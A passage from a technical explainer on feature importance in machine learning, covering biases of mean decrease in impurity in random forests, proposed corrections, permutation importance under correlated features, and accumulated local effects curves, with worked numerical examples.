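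Tree depth can greatly change a feature's MDI rank. Zhou and Hooker simulated 1,000 rows with one weakly informative binary feature and nine irrelevant features, most of which had more than two values. With trees of depth 3, the informative feature had an average rank of about 4. At depth 10, it ranked last in all 100 runs.

Li and Melikechi analyse an example in which the two faults combine. Let $Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is standard normal, $Z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. All three are independent. $X$ and $Z$ contribute equally to the target, so a fair normalised score would be 1/2 for each. But in fully grown trees, MDI tends to 2/3 for $X$ and 1/3 for $Z$.

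A single tree shows why. At the root, splitting on $Z$ removes a variance of 1, while the best split on $X$ removes about 0.64, so CART chooses $Z$. $Z$ is constant within each child node, so the tree can never split on it again and its score stays at 1. The remaining variance is 2, half from $X$ and half from the noise. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until no variance is left, and it can only split on $X$. $X$ is therefore credited with all of the noise variance as well as its own, or 2 out of 3.

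The same argument works for any target of the form $f(X) + g(Z) + \varepsilon$ with a binary $Z$, provided splitting on $Z$ reduces impurity more than the best first split on $X$. More data doesn't help, because 2/3 and 1/3 are the large-sample limits. The theorem leaves out row resampling and random feature selection, so it applies to CART trees but not directly to a standard random forest.

### Credit shared among correlated features

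Suppose a table of house sales lists floor area twice, in square metres and in square feet. Both columns put the houses in the same order, so at every node their best splits create the same child nodes and the same impurity decrease. A node's random draw of features is equally likely to include either column alone, and if it includes both, the tie is broken at random. Each split on floor area is therefore equally likely to use either column, so over many trees each column receives about half of the pair's importance.

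It also follows from symmetry that the two columns have equal expected scores, because swapping their names does not change how the forest grows. Li and Melikechi use this kind of argument to show that interchangeable continuous features have equal expected importance when none is related to the target.

If floor area has a normalised MDI of 0.4 and distance from the centre has 0.3, duplicating floor area could leave each copy with about 0.2 and put distance first. The pair's total can also rise a little, because floor area is now more likely to be among the features drawn at a node. With ten original features and three drawn per node, for example, that probability rises from 30% to 49%.

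Imperfect correlation can even rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated 1,000 rows from $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ and added three irrelevant features, each with a correlation of 0.8 with both $X_1$ and $X_2$. When the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ was only 0.5, the irrelevant features received the highest MDI scores. Because each irrelevant feature carries information about both relevant ones, its correlation with the target is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it offers better first splits.

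Whether this is an error depends on which kind of importance we want to measure. The three extra features have high marginal importance but zero conditional importance, and MDI mixes the two.

Researchers have reported correlation biases in opposite directions, but the findings are compatible. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, report that tree building favors correlated features. Agarwal and colleagues describe a bias against them. In their simulation, six relevant features belonged to a block of 50 correlated ones, and another 50 features were independent and irrelevant. When the signal was weak and the correlation strong, MDI ranked the independent noise features above the relevant ones. An irrelevant feature can gain importance when trees split on it instead of a relevant feature it is correlated with. A relevant feature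 with many such substitutes loses splits to them, which leaves more of the total importance for unrelated noise features.

### Repairing the choice of splits

Conditional inference forests separate the choice of feature from the choice of split point. At each node, the algorithm tests every feature for association with the target and computes a p-value. The test accounts for the number of categories, so a feature with 20 categories needs a stronger apparent association than a binary one. The algorithm picks the feature with the lowest p-value and only then looks for the best split point.

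Strobl and colleagues found that this removes the bias only if each tree also gets a sample drawn without replacement, for which they used a random 63.2% of the rows. A standard bootstrap sample repeats some rows and omits others, which exaggerates chance associations. The effect is worse for features with many categories, because each category has few rows. It doesn't disappear with more data, since the bootstrap samples grow too.

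Conditional inference trees don't use Gini impurity, so Strobl and colleagues scored them by permutation importance. When the probability of a positive outcome was 40% for one value of the binary feature and 60% for the other, a forest of these trees ranked the feature first in 73% of runs, compared with 41% for permutation importance from a standard forest. The statistical tests used to choose splits make the conditional inference forest slower. On a dataset of 876 rows, it took 4.8 seconds, while the standard forest took about 0.2.

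Li and Melikechi's remedy, which they call jittering, is much simpler. The analyst codes the categories as integers and adds a small random number to every entry, drawn uniformly between −δ and δ. A column of zeros and ones then has as many distinct values, and hence as many candidate splits, as a continuous column. Any δ below 0.5 keeps the categories apart, and Li and Melikechi use 0.0001. They recommend adding the noise once before training rather than drawing fresh noise for each tree, because this works with any software and the rankings are nearly as good. Across 51 benchmark datasets, jittering left the prediction errors of random forests and XGBoost essentially unchanged.

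In the example with $X$ and $Z$, jittering brings both normalised scores to 1/2. But the total is still 3, so each feature has an unnormalised score of 1.5, of which 0.5 is noise. Jittering spreads the credit for noise more evenly but doesn't remove it, so irrelevant features in a fully grown forest will still have positive scores.

### Scoring on out-of-bag rows

Removing that credit requires rows that were not used to choose the splits. A forest already has them, because each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the rows, called the tree's out-of-bag rows. Li and colleagues show that sending these rows down the tree and recomputing the impurity decreases does not remove the credit.

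Suppose a tree splits on an irrelevant feature at a node where half of the targets are 1 and half are 0. In the training rows, the split happens to create two equal groups with averages of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, which reduces the variance by 0.09. In the out-of-bag rows, the averages fall above or below 0.5 only by chance.

| Out-of-bag averages (left, right) | Impurity decrease recomputed | Covariance with the training contributions |
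|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.55 | +0.0025 | +0.015 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | +0.0025 | −0.015 |

The recomputed decrease is positive either way, because it compares each group with its own new average. For their measure, MDI-oob, Li and colleagues instead keep the contributions from training, here −0.3 on the left and +0.3 on the right, and calculate their covariance with the out-of-bag targets. The score is negative if the out-of-bag rows contradict the split, so chance results tend to cancel out over many splits.

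They tested it on 1,000 simulated rows with 50 features, each with between 2 and 51 distinct values. Five of the ten features with the fewest values were relevant. They measured success by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature outscores a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For classification with fully grown trees, ordinary MDI had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually ranked the irrelevant feature higher. Recomputing impurity on out-of-bag rows gave 0.18, and MDI-oob gave 0.76. With at least 100 rows per leaf, ordinary MDI reached 0.63 and MDI-oob stayed about the same at 0.75.

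Zhou and Hooker developed a similar correction, unbiased feature importance (UFI). For classification, they replace the squared class shares in the Gini index with products of training and out-of-bag shares:

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 1 - \sum_k p_k\, p'_k$$

For regression, Zhou and Hooker add the out-of-bag change in squared error to the training decrease. In the example, if the out-of-bag averages are 0.5 on both sides, the training averages raise the out-of-bag error by 0.09, which cancels the spurious decrease of 0.09. They prove that a feature has an expected score of zero if it is unrelated to the target in every region of the data. They object that MDI-oob has no such guarantee, although the two measures performed about equally well in tests by Li and colleagues. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) presents both measures as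 special cases of one formula, which combines the two Gini indices with a penalty for the gap between training and out-of-bag class shares. It also shows that multiplying the out-of-bag Gini index by $N/(N-1)$, a standard correction for small samples, makes the obvious approach unbiased for irrelevant features too.

In the census data, the random column had a UFI score close to zero. But an expected score of zero doesn't guarantee a score near zero in any one dataset. Zhou and Hooker found that the scores of irrelevant features varied more if the features were continuous or had many categories, so such a feature can still rank too high by chance.

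Another approach estimates the bias and subtracts it. Earlier researchers did this by adding uninformative artificial features resembling the real ones and measuring how much importance the artificial features received. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a faster version that takes almost no longer than ordinary Gini importance. In Zhou and Hooker's test with nine irrelevant features, this version ranked the informative feature about second on average in deep trees, slightly behind UFI.

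### How the repairs compare

Li and Melikechi compared jittering with UFI and conditional inference forests on simulated datasets with 200 rows, 25 continuous features and 25 binary ones. Five features of each type affected the target, and the signal was as strong as the noise when the features were independent. In the correlated settings, each binary feature was paired with a continuous one, and the two had a correlation of 0.71. The table gives the average AUC over 100 runs.

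| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, non-linear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, MDI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Forest, noise added once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Forest, new noise per tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| UFI (out-of-bag) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
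| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost, noise added once | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The 0.80 for ordinary MDI is weaker than it looks, because a method that ranked features perfectly within each type but placed every continuous feature above every binary one would still score 0.75. The ordinary forest often placed all 25 continuous features first. Jittering removes most of this bias, but correlation remains a problem, since every method did worse in the correlated linear setting than in the independent one. With per-tree noise, jittering's lead over UFI was also only 0.04 to 0.07, about the same size as the standard deviations across runs.

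Jittering barely changed the XGBoost rankings, possibly because XGBoost limits tree depth by default, so its trees fit less noise than a forest's fully grown trees. Jittering did help when Li and Melikechi fed XGBoost's scores into a procedure that selects features while controlling the expected share of false discoveries. Without jittering, that share tended to exceed its target.

They also tested the selection procedure on real datasets, after adding a shuffled, and therefore irrelevant, copy of every feature. In a chemistry dataset with 41 features, selection based on an ordinary forest picked an average of 14.7 copies, all of them continuous. With jittering, it picked none.

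Li and Melikechi began this work after noticing that random forests gave low importance to cancer stage, an established predictor of survival. In data on 306 bladder cancer patients, they ranked stage against age and 423 continuous microRNA measurements, using 50 random seeds. The median rank of stage was 36 with an ordinary forest, 40.5 with a conditional inference forest, 2.5 with UFI and 1 with jittering. This is only one feature in one dataset, but it suggests that unbiased split selection alone may not be enough when a useful categorical feature is ranked among hundreds of continuous ones.

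### MDI+ and Local MDI+

Agarwal and colleagues go further and replace the model behind the score. Their method, MDI+, starts from a trained tree.

1. It creates one column for each split, with one value for rows in the left child, another for rows in the right child and zero for all other rows. An ordinary linear regression on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. MDI+ then adds the original features that the tree used, because step-shaped columns are inefficient at describing smooth relationships.
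2. It fits a new regression to all of these columns, with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting.
3. For each feature, it predicts the target using only the columns that come from that feature and sets the others to their averages. It predicts each row with coefficients estimated without that row.
4. It compares these predictions with the target, using $R^2$ or another measure that suits the data, and averages the results over the trees.

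The penalty and the leave-one-out predictions are meant to reduce the credit that MDI gives to noise. In a simulation with one informative binary feature and four irrelevant features with more possible values, MDI was the only measure tested that failed to identify the informative one. In the simulation with a block of 50 correlated features, MDI+, MDI-oob and permutation importance all ranked the relevant features first at every level of correlation.

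MDI+ was also more stable than the out-of-bag measures. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the response of 472 cancer cell lines to 24 drugs from the activity of 5,000 genes, and repeated the analysis on 32 random splits of the data. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest distinct genes in its top ten across the splits. MDI-oob and permutation importance were much less stable than the other measures, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to scoring on fewer rows.

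The main drawback is that MDI+ describes the refitted model rather than the original forest. The refitted model predicted better for 23 of the 24 drugs, so this may be an advantage for someone studying genes. It is less helpful to a bank that needs to explain the forest it uses.

In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) extended the method to single predictions. After the regression step, they multiply a row's values in each column by the fitted coefficients and add up the products for each feature. They then average these sums over the trees to get each feature's contribution to that prediction. They tested the scores on 12 datasets by keeping only the top-ranked features in each training row, replacing the others with their averages and training a new forest. When they kept 10% of the features, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25 among four methods, compared with 2.17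 for LIME and 2.83 for TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees. The test shows that Local MDI+ finds predictive features, but not that its scores accurately describe the original forest.

### Weighting against correlation

Fröhlich and colleagues adjust for correlation between features while growing the trees. At each node, they weight the rows separately for each candidate feature, so that the feature becomes approximately independent of all the others. For example, if large houses are mostly far from the centre, large central houses get more weight when the algorithm evaluates floor area. The algorithm then chooses the split with the largest weighted impurity decrease. Researchers use the same idea in causal inference to make treated and untreated patients comparable.

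Strong weights make the algorithm rely on a few unusual rows, so the analyst sets a minimum effective sample size. Lowering this minimum removes more of the correlation and improves the importance scores, but worsens predictions. In simulations with various correlation patterns, the weighting consistently improved the importance scores, and accuracy on data like the training data stayed similar.

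### What each repair leaves

| Repair | Bias towards many splits | Credit for noise | Correlated features | Changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional inference forest with subsampling | Removed | Averages out with permutation importance | Not addressed | Yes |
| MDI-oob and UFI | Largely averages out, with more random error for many-valued features | Largely averages out | Left open | No |
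| Jittering | Largely removed | Remains, but more evenly shared | Not addressed | Slightly |
| MDI+ and Local MDI+ | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Yes |
| Local sample weighting | Not addressed | Not addressed | Reduced | Yes |

Li and Melikechi tested jittering and out-of-bag scoring only separately, though combining them seems natural because they address different faults. When two features are exact copies, no repair can find the right division of importance between them, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Weighting fails too, since no set of weights can make a varying feature independent of its own duplicate. An analyst can only score the copies as a group or drop one of them.

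None of the repairs fixes the difficulty greedy splitting has with features that matter mainly in combination. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, simulated pairs of interacting genetic variants among about a hundred others. Gini importance ranked the interacting variants fairly high in most scenarios, and generally higher than permutation importance did. But variants with effects of their own often ranked above them, and the scores did not show which variants interacted.

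## How does permutation importance measure what a trained network relies on?

Unlike MDI and its corrected versions, permutation importance works the same way for a neural network as for a forest. If it ranks the features differently in the two models, the choice of measure can't be the reason. The difference may still be misleading, because shuffling one of several correlated features creates rows unlike any in the data, and forests and networks make different errors on such rows.

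### The algorithm

1. Compute the trained model's average loss on a set of rows.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the rows, leaving the target and all other columns alone.
3. Compute the loss again, without retraining the model. The increase is the feature's score for this shuffle.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles and average the scores.
5. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

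Shuffling keeps a column's values, and therefore their average and spread, but breaks their link with the target and with the other features. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, write the score as

$$\text{PI}(j) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\hat f$ the trained model, $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ all the others. A score can be negative, either by chance or because the model has learned a relationship in the wrong direction.

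*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the measure for forests and applied it tree by tree. The method measures each tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag rows, shuffles the feature among those rows and measures again. The feature's score is the average drop in accuracy over the trees. Neural network researchers had used a similar test since the 1990s, adding noise to one input at a time. Fisher and colleagues generalized Breiman's version by shuffling the inputs of the whole model instead of those of each tree, which gives the model reliance defined earlier. They also replaced random shuffles with an average over all pairs of rows, in which every row receives the feature value of every other row in turn. With $n$ rows this takes $n(n-1)$ predictions, so for large tables they suggest splitting the rows into two halves and swapping values between them.

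Breiman's out-of-bag version and the general version, which shuffles the inputs of the whole model, can give quite different scores for the same forest. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, computed both for a forest with three useful features. The general version, applied to the training rows, gave the three features similar scores, while the out-of-bag version gave almost all of the importance to one of them. A network has no out-of-bag rows, so a fair comparison with a forest has to use the general version for both.

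### Rows, loss and repeats

Ewald and colleagues recommend computing the scores on rows that the model did not see in training. A model that has memorised noise uses the noise features to reproduce its training targets, so shuffling them raises the training error even though they are useless for predicting new rows. MDI similarly gives credit to splits on noise, but with permutation importance the analyst can avoid the problem by using other rows. Fisher and colleagues prove that training rows can be good enough if the class of models is simple enough for the number of rows, though large networks are not an obvious case for relying on that result.

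The loss determines which kinds of reliance permutation importance can detect. Suppose a feature affects how widely house prices scatter around their average but not the average itself. The best model under squared error ignores this feature, so the feature's permutation importance is zero even though it is related to the target. Accuracy doesn't reflect a change in a predicted probability unless the predicted class also changes. Log loss does, but it is infinite if a model gives the correct class a probability of zero.

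Zhu and Apley note that scikit-learn and the R package iml shuffle each column five times by default, and that at least 30 shuffles are recommended. More shuffles reduce the variation in scores caused by shuffling, but they don't show how much retraining the network from other starting weights or on other rows would change the scores. Measuring that requires retraining on resampled data, and the software by Burk and colleagues warns users who do this fewer than ten times.

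Fisher and colleagues also ask how much any good model could rely on a feature. They consider all models of a given class whose loss is close to that of a reference model, and report the lowest and highest model reliance among them. If even the highest value is low, dropping the feature does little harm to performance. They give procedures for linear models and some of their extensions, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

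### The ten-row table again

In the ten-row table, the target is 1 exactly when A and B are equal, so changing either feature alone changes the answer this rule gives. Shuffling one feature therefore makes a model that has learned the rule wrong in exactly the rows where that feature's value changes. A is 1 in half of the rows, so shuffling changes a value with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. B is 1 in eight of the ten rows, which gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. These are the average losses of accuracy for any model that has learned the rule, including a network and both of the trees discussed earlier.

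| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI, tree that splits on A first | 0.18 | 0.32 | B |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling | 0.50 | 0.32 | A |

Both rows of the table are correct. They differ only in A's score, since B gets 0.32 in both. MDI gives A 0.18, which is what A contributes alone, because the tree split on A before using B. Permutation importance shuffles A while the model still has the correct values of B, so A's score is everything it adds once B is known, which is 0.50.

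The gap between 0.18 and 0.50 comes from the interaction. MDI counts it once, for the feature the tree happened to split on second. Permutation importance counts it for both features, because shuffling either one destroys the interaction. The permutation scores therefore add up to 0.82, although the model's accuracy is only 0.50 better than guessing, so they are not shares of a total as normalised MDI scores are.

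Losses of accuracy match decreases in the Gini index here for a mathematical reason. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for a perfect model with independent features, permuting a feature raises the squared error by twice the variance that remains in the target once all the other features are known. For a target coded 0 and 1, this increase equals the remaining Gini index.

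The ratio form of model reliance doesn't work for this table because the model makes no errors, so the ratio would divide by zero. Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference instead of a ratio. Their average over all pairs of rows never gives a row its own value back, so the scores are slightly higher, at 0.56 and 0.36, in the same order.

The table also shows why repeated shuffles matter. A single shuffle of A can lower accuracy by anything from 0 to 1, and a single shuffle of B by 0 to 0.4. If an analyst shuffles each column once, A ranks first in about 65% of cases, the two tie in 28%, and B ranks first in 7%. With 30 repeats, A would almost always rank first.

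All of these values depend on the model having learned the rule. A network that had learned only to predict A would be right in eight rows out of ten. Its accuracy would fall by 0.30 when A is shuffled and would not change when B is shuffled, although B is necessary for perfect prediction. In the genetic simulations by Wright and colleagues with moderate effects, permutation importance seldom ranked both interacting variants near the top unless each also had its own effect in the same direction. This may be partly because the models learned the interactions only weakly.

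### Correlated features in a linear model

A and B are independent, which is unusual for real features. The effect of correlation is easiest to see in a linear model that is exactly right. Suppose the model gives coefficient $b$ to a feature $X$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and that $X$ has a correlation of $r$ with one other feature.

Ordinary shuffling replaces $X$ with an unrelated value $X'$ from the same column, so the prediction changes by $b(X' - X)$. The average square of this change is $b^2(1 + 1) = 2b^2$, so squared error rises by $2b^2$ regardless of the correlation.

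Conditional shuffling instead draws the new value from those that are plausible given the other features. The other feature already accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance of $X$, so only $1 - r^2$ is left to vary:

$$\text{ordinary: } 2b^2 \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } 2b^2(1 - r^2)$$

With $b = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, the error rises by 2 under ordinary shuffling and by 0.38 under conditional shuffling. The ordinary score measures how strongly the model responds to the feature, while the conditional score measures how much the feature contributes beyond what the other features already provide.

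The permutation importance of correlated features depends on how training divided the weight between them. If two columns are near copies and the model gives one of them a coefficient of 1, that column scores 2. If the model gives each a coefficient of 0.5, each scores only 0.5. Researchers often warn that the measure understates correlated features, and *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), a mathematical study that applies it, explains that the model can extract similar information from the other feature. But a trained model can't shift its reliance to that feature after the shuffle, because its weights are fixed.

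Training can also raise the scores. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to data in which two features were near copies of each other and were unrelated to the target. The model included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is almost exactly zero in every real row. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, and by the formula above this term alone would give each feature a score of about 0.26. The scores are correct as a description of the model, which responds to both features, but they are not evidence that either feature is related to the target.

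### Why shuffling forces extrapolation

Linear models behave the same way everywhere, even at combinations of features that never occur, but flexible models don't. Shuffling the number of rooms in the house-price table will give nine rooms to some flats of 40 square metres. In the gamma-ray data of *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, one feature is calculated from three others by a formula, so nearly every shuffled row is mathematically impossible. The model extrapolates at such points, because no training row constrained its output there.

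In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019; later version with Siyu Zhou, 2021) argue that correlation between features makes ordinary shuffling unreliable for flexible models. Their main simulation used 2,000 rows and ten features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, with a weight of 1 for $X_1$ to $X_5$ and weights from 0 to 1.5 for the rest. When all the features were independent, a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model gave the same ranking. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked these two above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and frequently above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear model's ranking stayed correct.

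To find out why, Hooker and Mentch simplified the problem to two features with a correlation of 0.9, of which only $X_1$ affects the target. All the training rows lie near the diagonal, where both features are low or both are high. Shuffling also creates rows with a low $X_1$ and a high $X_2$. In that empty corner, each tree predicts an average from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where its splits fall. Some trees therefore predict as if $X_1$ were high, so shuffling the irrelevant $X_2$ changes the forest's predictions. This is a bias, because it pulls the forest in the same direction every time. The networks' predictions in the empty corners instead varied greatly from one trained network to the next, so a feature could look important in one network and not in another.

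Later simulations support this distinction but suggest that correlation often distorts importance scores less in networks than in forests. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test and found that correlation inflated the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the forest, while the network's scores stayed close to their values for independent features. The forest's lower accuracy may have contributed to this difference, since it explained 85% of the variance in new data and the network explained 99%.

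Zhu and Apley removed that complication by tuning a network, a boosted tree model and a random forest to nearly the same accuracy, a cross-validated $R^2$ of about 0.97. They used 10,000 rows and four features. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have equally large effects, $X_3$ has a smaller one and $X_4$ has none. The correlation between $X_2$ and $X_3$ is 0.9. The table gives the square root of the rise in squared error. The first row comes from shuffling the inputs of the true function, which involves no extrapolation error.

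| Model | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |

The network's scores are almost exactly right, while the forest ranks $X_3$ above $X_2$. The forest predicted much less accurately than the network on test rows with independent features, which included many combinations missing from the training data. So two models can predict equally well on real rows and still get different permutation rankings because they behave differently on rows that never occur.

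With few rows, the network's scores become unstable. In another simulation, Zhu and Apley trained 100 networks on separate samples of 200 rows, with two nearly identical features of about equal importance. The average scores were close, at 0.47 and 0.51, but in the most extreme case they were 0.20 and 0.93. A network can also be affected more than a forest on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues studied the Boston housing data, which has only 506 rows. The network's score for highway access was about four times as high under ordinary shuffling as under their version of conditional shuffling, while the forest's scores changed much less. Their most accurate model, a linear regression with pairwise interactions, was affected most. Its score for the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to 0.72 under conditional shuffling.

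### Conditional shuffling and refitting

Conditional shuffling keeps the new rows realistic, but it requires a second model to work out which values are plausible. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for forests in 2008 that groups rows with similar values of the correlated features, using each tree's split points as boundaries, and shuffles only within those groups. If many features are correlated, the groups have to be wide to contain enough rows, so the model must again extrapolate to some unrealistic rows.

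Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from all the others, then shuffling only the prediction errors and adding them back to the predictions. This can still produce values outside the range of the data, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal scale, then convert the results back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal on that scale. In the ten-feature test, conditional shuffling should lower the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The network's scores came close to 0.033, while the forest's varied more. Burk and colleagues offer several other ways of drawing plausible values. Assuming a normal distribution is fast but works only for continuous features, and the tree-based methods that also handle categories are slower.

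Refitting the model without the feature, the comparison behind algorithm reliance, avoids artificial rows. In the linear example, the refitted model uses the correlated feature as a substitute, and the squared error rises by $b^2(1 - r^2)$, or 0.19. That is half the conditional score, so the two methods rank the features of such a model identically. In the ten-row table, the best model without A loses 0.50 in accuracy and the best model without B loses 0.20, so A still ranks first. The drawback is that each feature requires at least one new training run, and networks need several because their training is random.

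The choice between shuffling and refitting can change conclusions on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest and compared the out-of-bag permutation scores with those from shuffling a column and retraining the forest. Temperature was important in the out-of-bag scores but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because other columns carry much of the same information. An analyst who kept only the top features from the out-of-bag ranking might have chosen temperature over the year column, which Hooker and Mentch warn could harm later analysis.

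Zhu and Apley object that conditional shuffling and refitting understate the importance of correlated features. Suppose a correct linear model has two features with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a third, independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5.

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
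| Refitting without the feature | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Conditional shuffling and refitting both rank $X_3$ first, although a change in $X_1$ or $X_2$ moves the prediction twice as far. As the correlation approaches 1, the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ fall to zero, so dropping every low-scoring feature would remove both. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect, which they call compensation, but regard extrapolation as the worse problem. Zhu and Apley consider the two equally serious.

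The score of 0.38 is too low as a measure of how the model responds to $X_1$, but correct as a measure of what $X_1$ adds to $X_2$. Ewald and colleagues show that, estimation error aside, a non-zero conditional score means the feature carries information about the target that the other features lack, even if the model is poor. A non-zero ordinary score does not guarantee this, as the cancelling term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ shows.

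Shuffling correlated features together, moving their values as a block, partly solves this problem. In the linear example, shuffling $X_1$ and $X_2$ jointly raises the squared error by 7.6. If their coefficients had opposite signs, it would rise by only 0.4, although the individual scores would be the same. As Hooker and Mentch point out, this joint importance can't be calculated from any combination of single-feature scores. But joint shuffling doesn't separate the two features' contributions, and it still forces extrapolation if the block is correlated with features outside it. Zhu and Apley prefer to build the score from ALE, which moves each feature only a short distance from its real value.

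## What does ALE show, and how does it become an importance score?

An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature increases. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016; journal version 2020) introduced the method for tabular data with strongly correlated features. The simplest importance score is the curve's variance, but this can be zero for a feature that the model depends on, so Apley and Zhu later proposed scores that include interactions.

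### Computing the curve

1. Divide the feature's range into $K$ intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, make two predictions, one with the feature at the lower edge of the row's own interval and one with it at the upper edge. Leave all other features alone.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right.
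5. Shift the curve up or down so that its average over the rows is zero.

Before the shift, the height of the curve at $x$ is

$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \big[ f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j}) \big]$$

where interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and holds $n_k$ rows, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features of row $i$.

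Suppose a model predicts the prices of six houses in thousands of euros. Each interval of floor area contains one house near the centre and one further out.

| Interval (m²) | House | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 | Central | 200 | 260 | 60 | 40 |
| | Outlying | 140 | 160 | 20 | |
| 60–90 | Central | 260 | 340 | 80 | 60 |
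| | Outlying | 160 | 200 | 40 | |
| 90–140 | Central | 340 | 390 | 50 | 30 |
| | Outlying | 200 | 210 | 10 | |

The running totals of the averages are 40, 100 and 130 at the upper edges of the three intervals. Apley and Zhu's estimator gives every row the value at the upper edge of its interval, so the mean is 90. Subtracting this mean centres the curve, which then passes through −90 at 40 square metres, −50 at 60, 10 at 90 and 40 at 140. It rises most between 60 and 90 square metres, where the extra space adds 60,000 euros to the average prediction.

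### Comparison with partial dependence

The older and more popular method is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. It sets the feature to the same value in every row and averages the predictions:

$$\text{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, x_{i,-j})$$

In the example, partial dependence gives a curve of the same shape, because every interval has the same mix of central and outlying houses. If all large houses were outlying, partial dependence would still use the model's prediction for a central house of 140 square metres, which is the same extrapolation that shuffling causes. ALE would use only outlying houses in the top interval.

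Averaging the predictions for houses that really are about 140 square metres also avoids extrapolation, but if large houses are mostly far from the centre, the average mixes the effect of size with the effect of distance. ALE avoids this by subtracting two predictions for the same row. For the function $x_1 + x_2^2$, the $x_2^2$ term is the same in both predictions and cancels, leaving only the effect of $x_1$.

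Apley and Zhu tested this function on 200 rows in which the two features were nearly equal. They fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, and its ALE curves were close to the true straight line and parabola. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was much too high at small values, because the tree overestimated the target in a corner without data. They then added noise and trained 50 neural networks on fresh samples. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

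The two methods can also give different results for the same model of real data. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington. The ALE curve shows rentals rising until the temperature feels like about 26 °C and then falling, while the partial dependence curve keeps rising even above 40 °C. The true effect is unknown, but the ALE curve is far more plausible.

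For an additive model, where the prediction is a sum of separate functions of the features, both methods recover each function up to a constant. It still isn't safe to read an ALE curve as the result of moving one feature across its whole range while holding the others fixed, because, as Apley and Zhu warn, such a move can leave the region covered by the data. Each interval of the curve describes only the rows whose values for that feature fall within it.

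### Intervals and sample size

ALE needs two predictions per row, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one prediction per row for every point on the curve. More intervals give an ALE curve finer detail, but each average then uses fewer rows.

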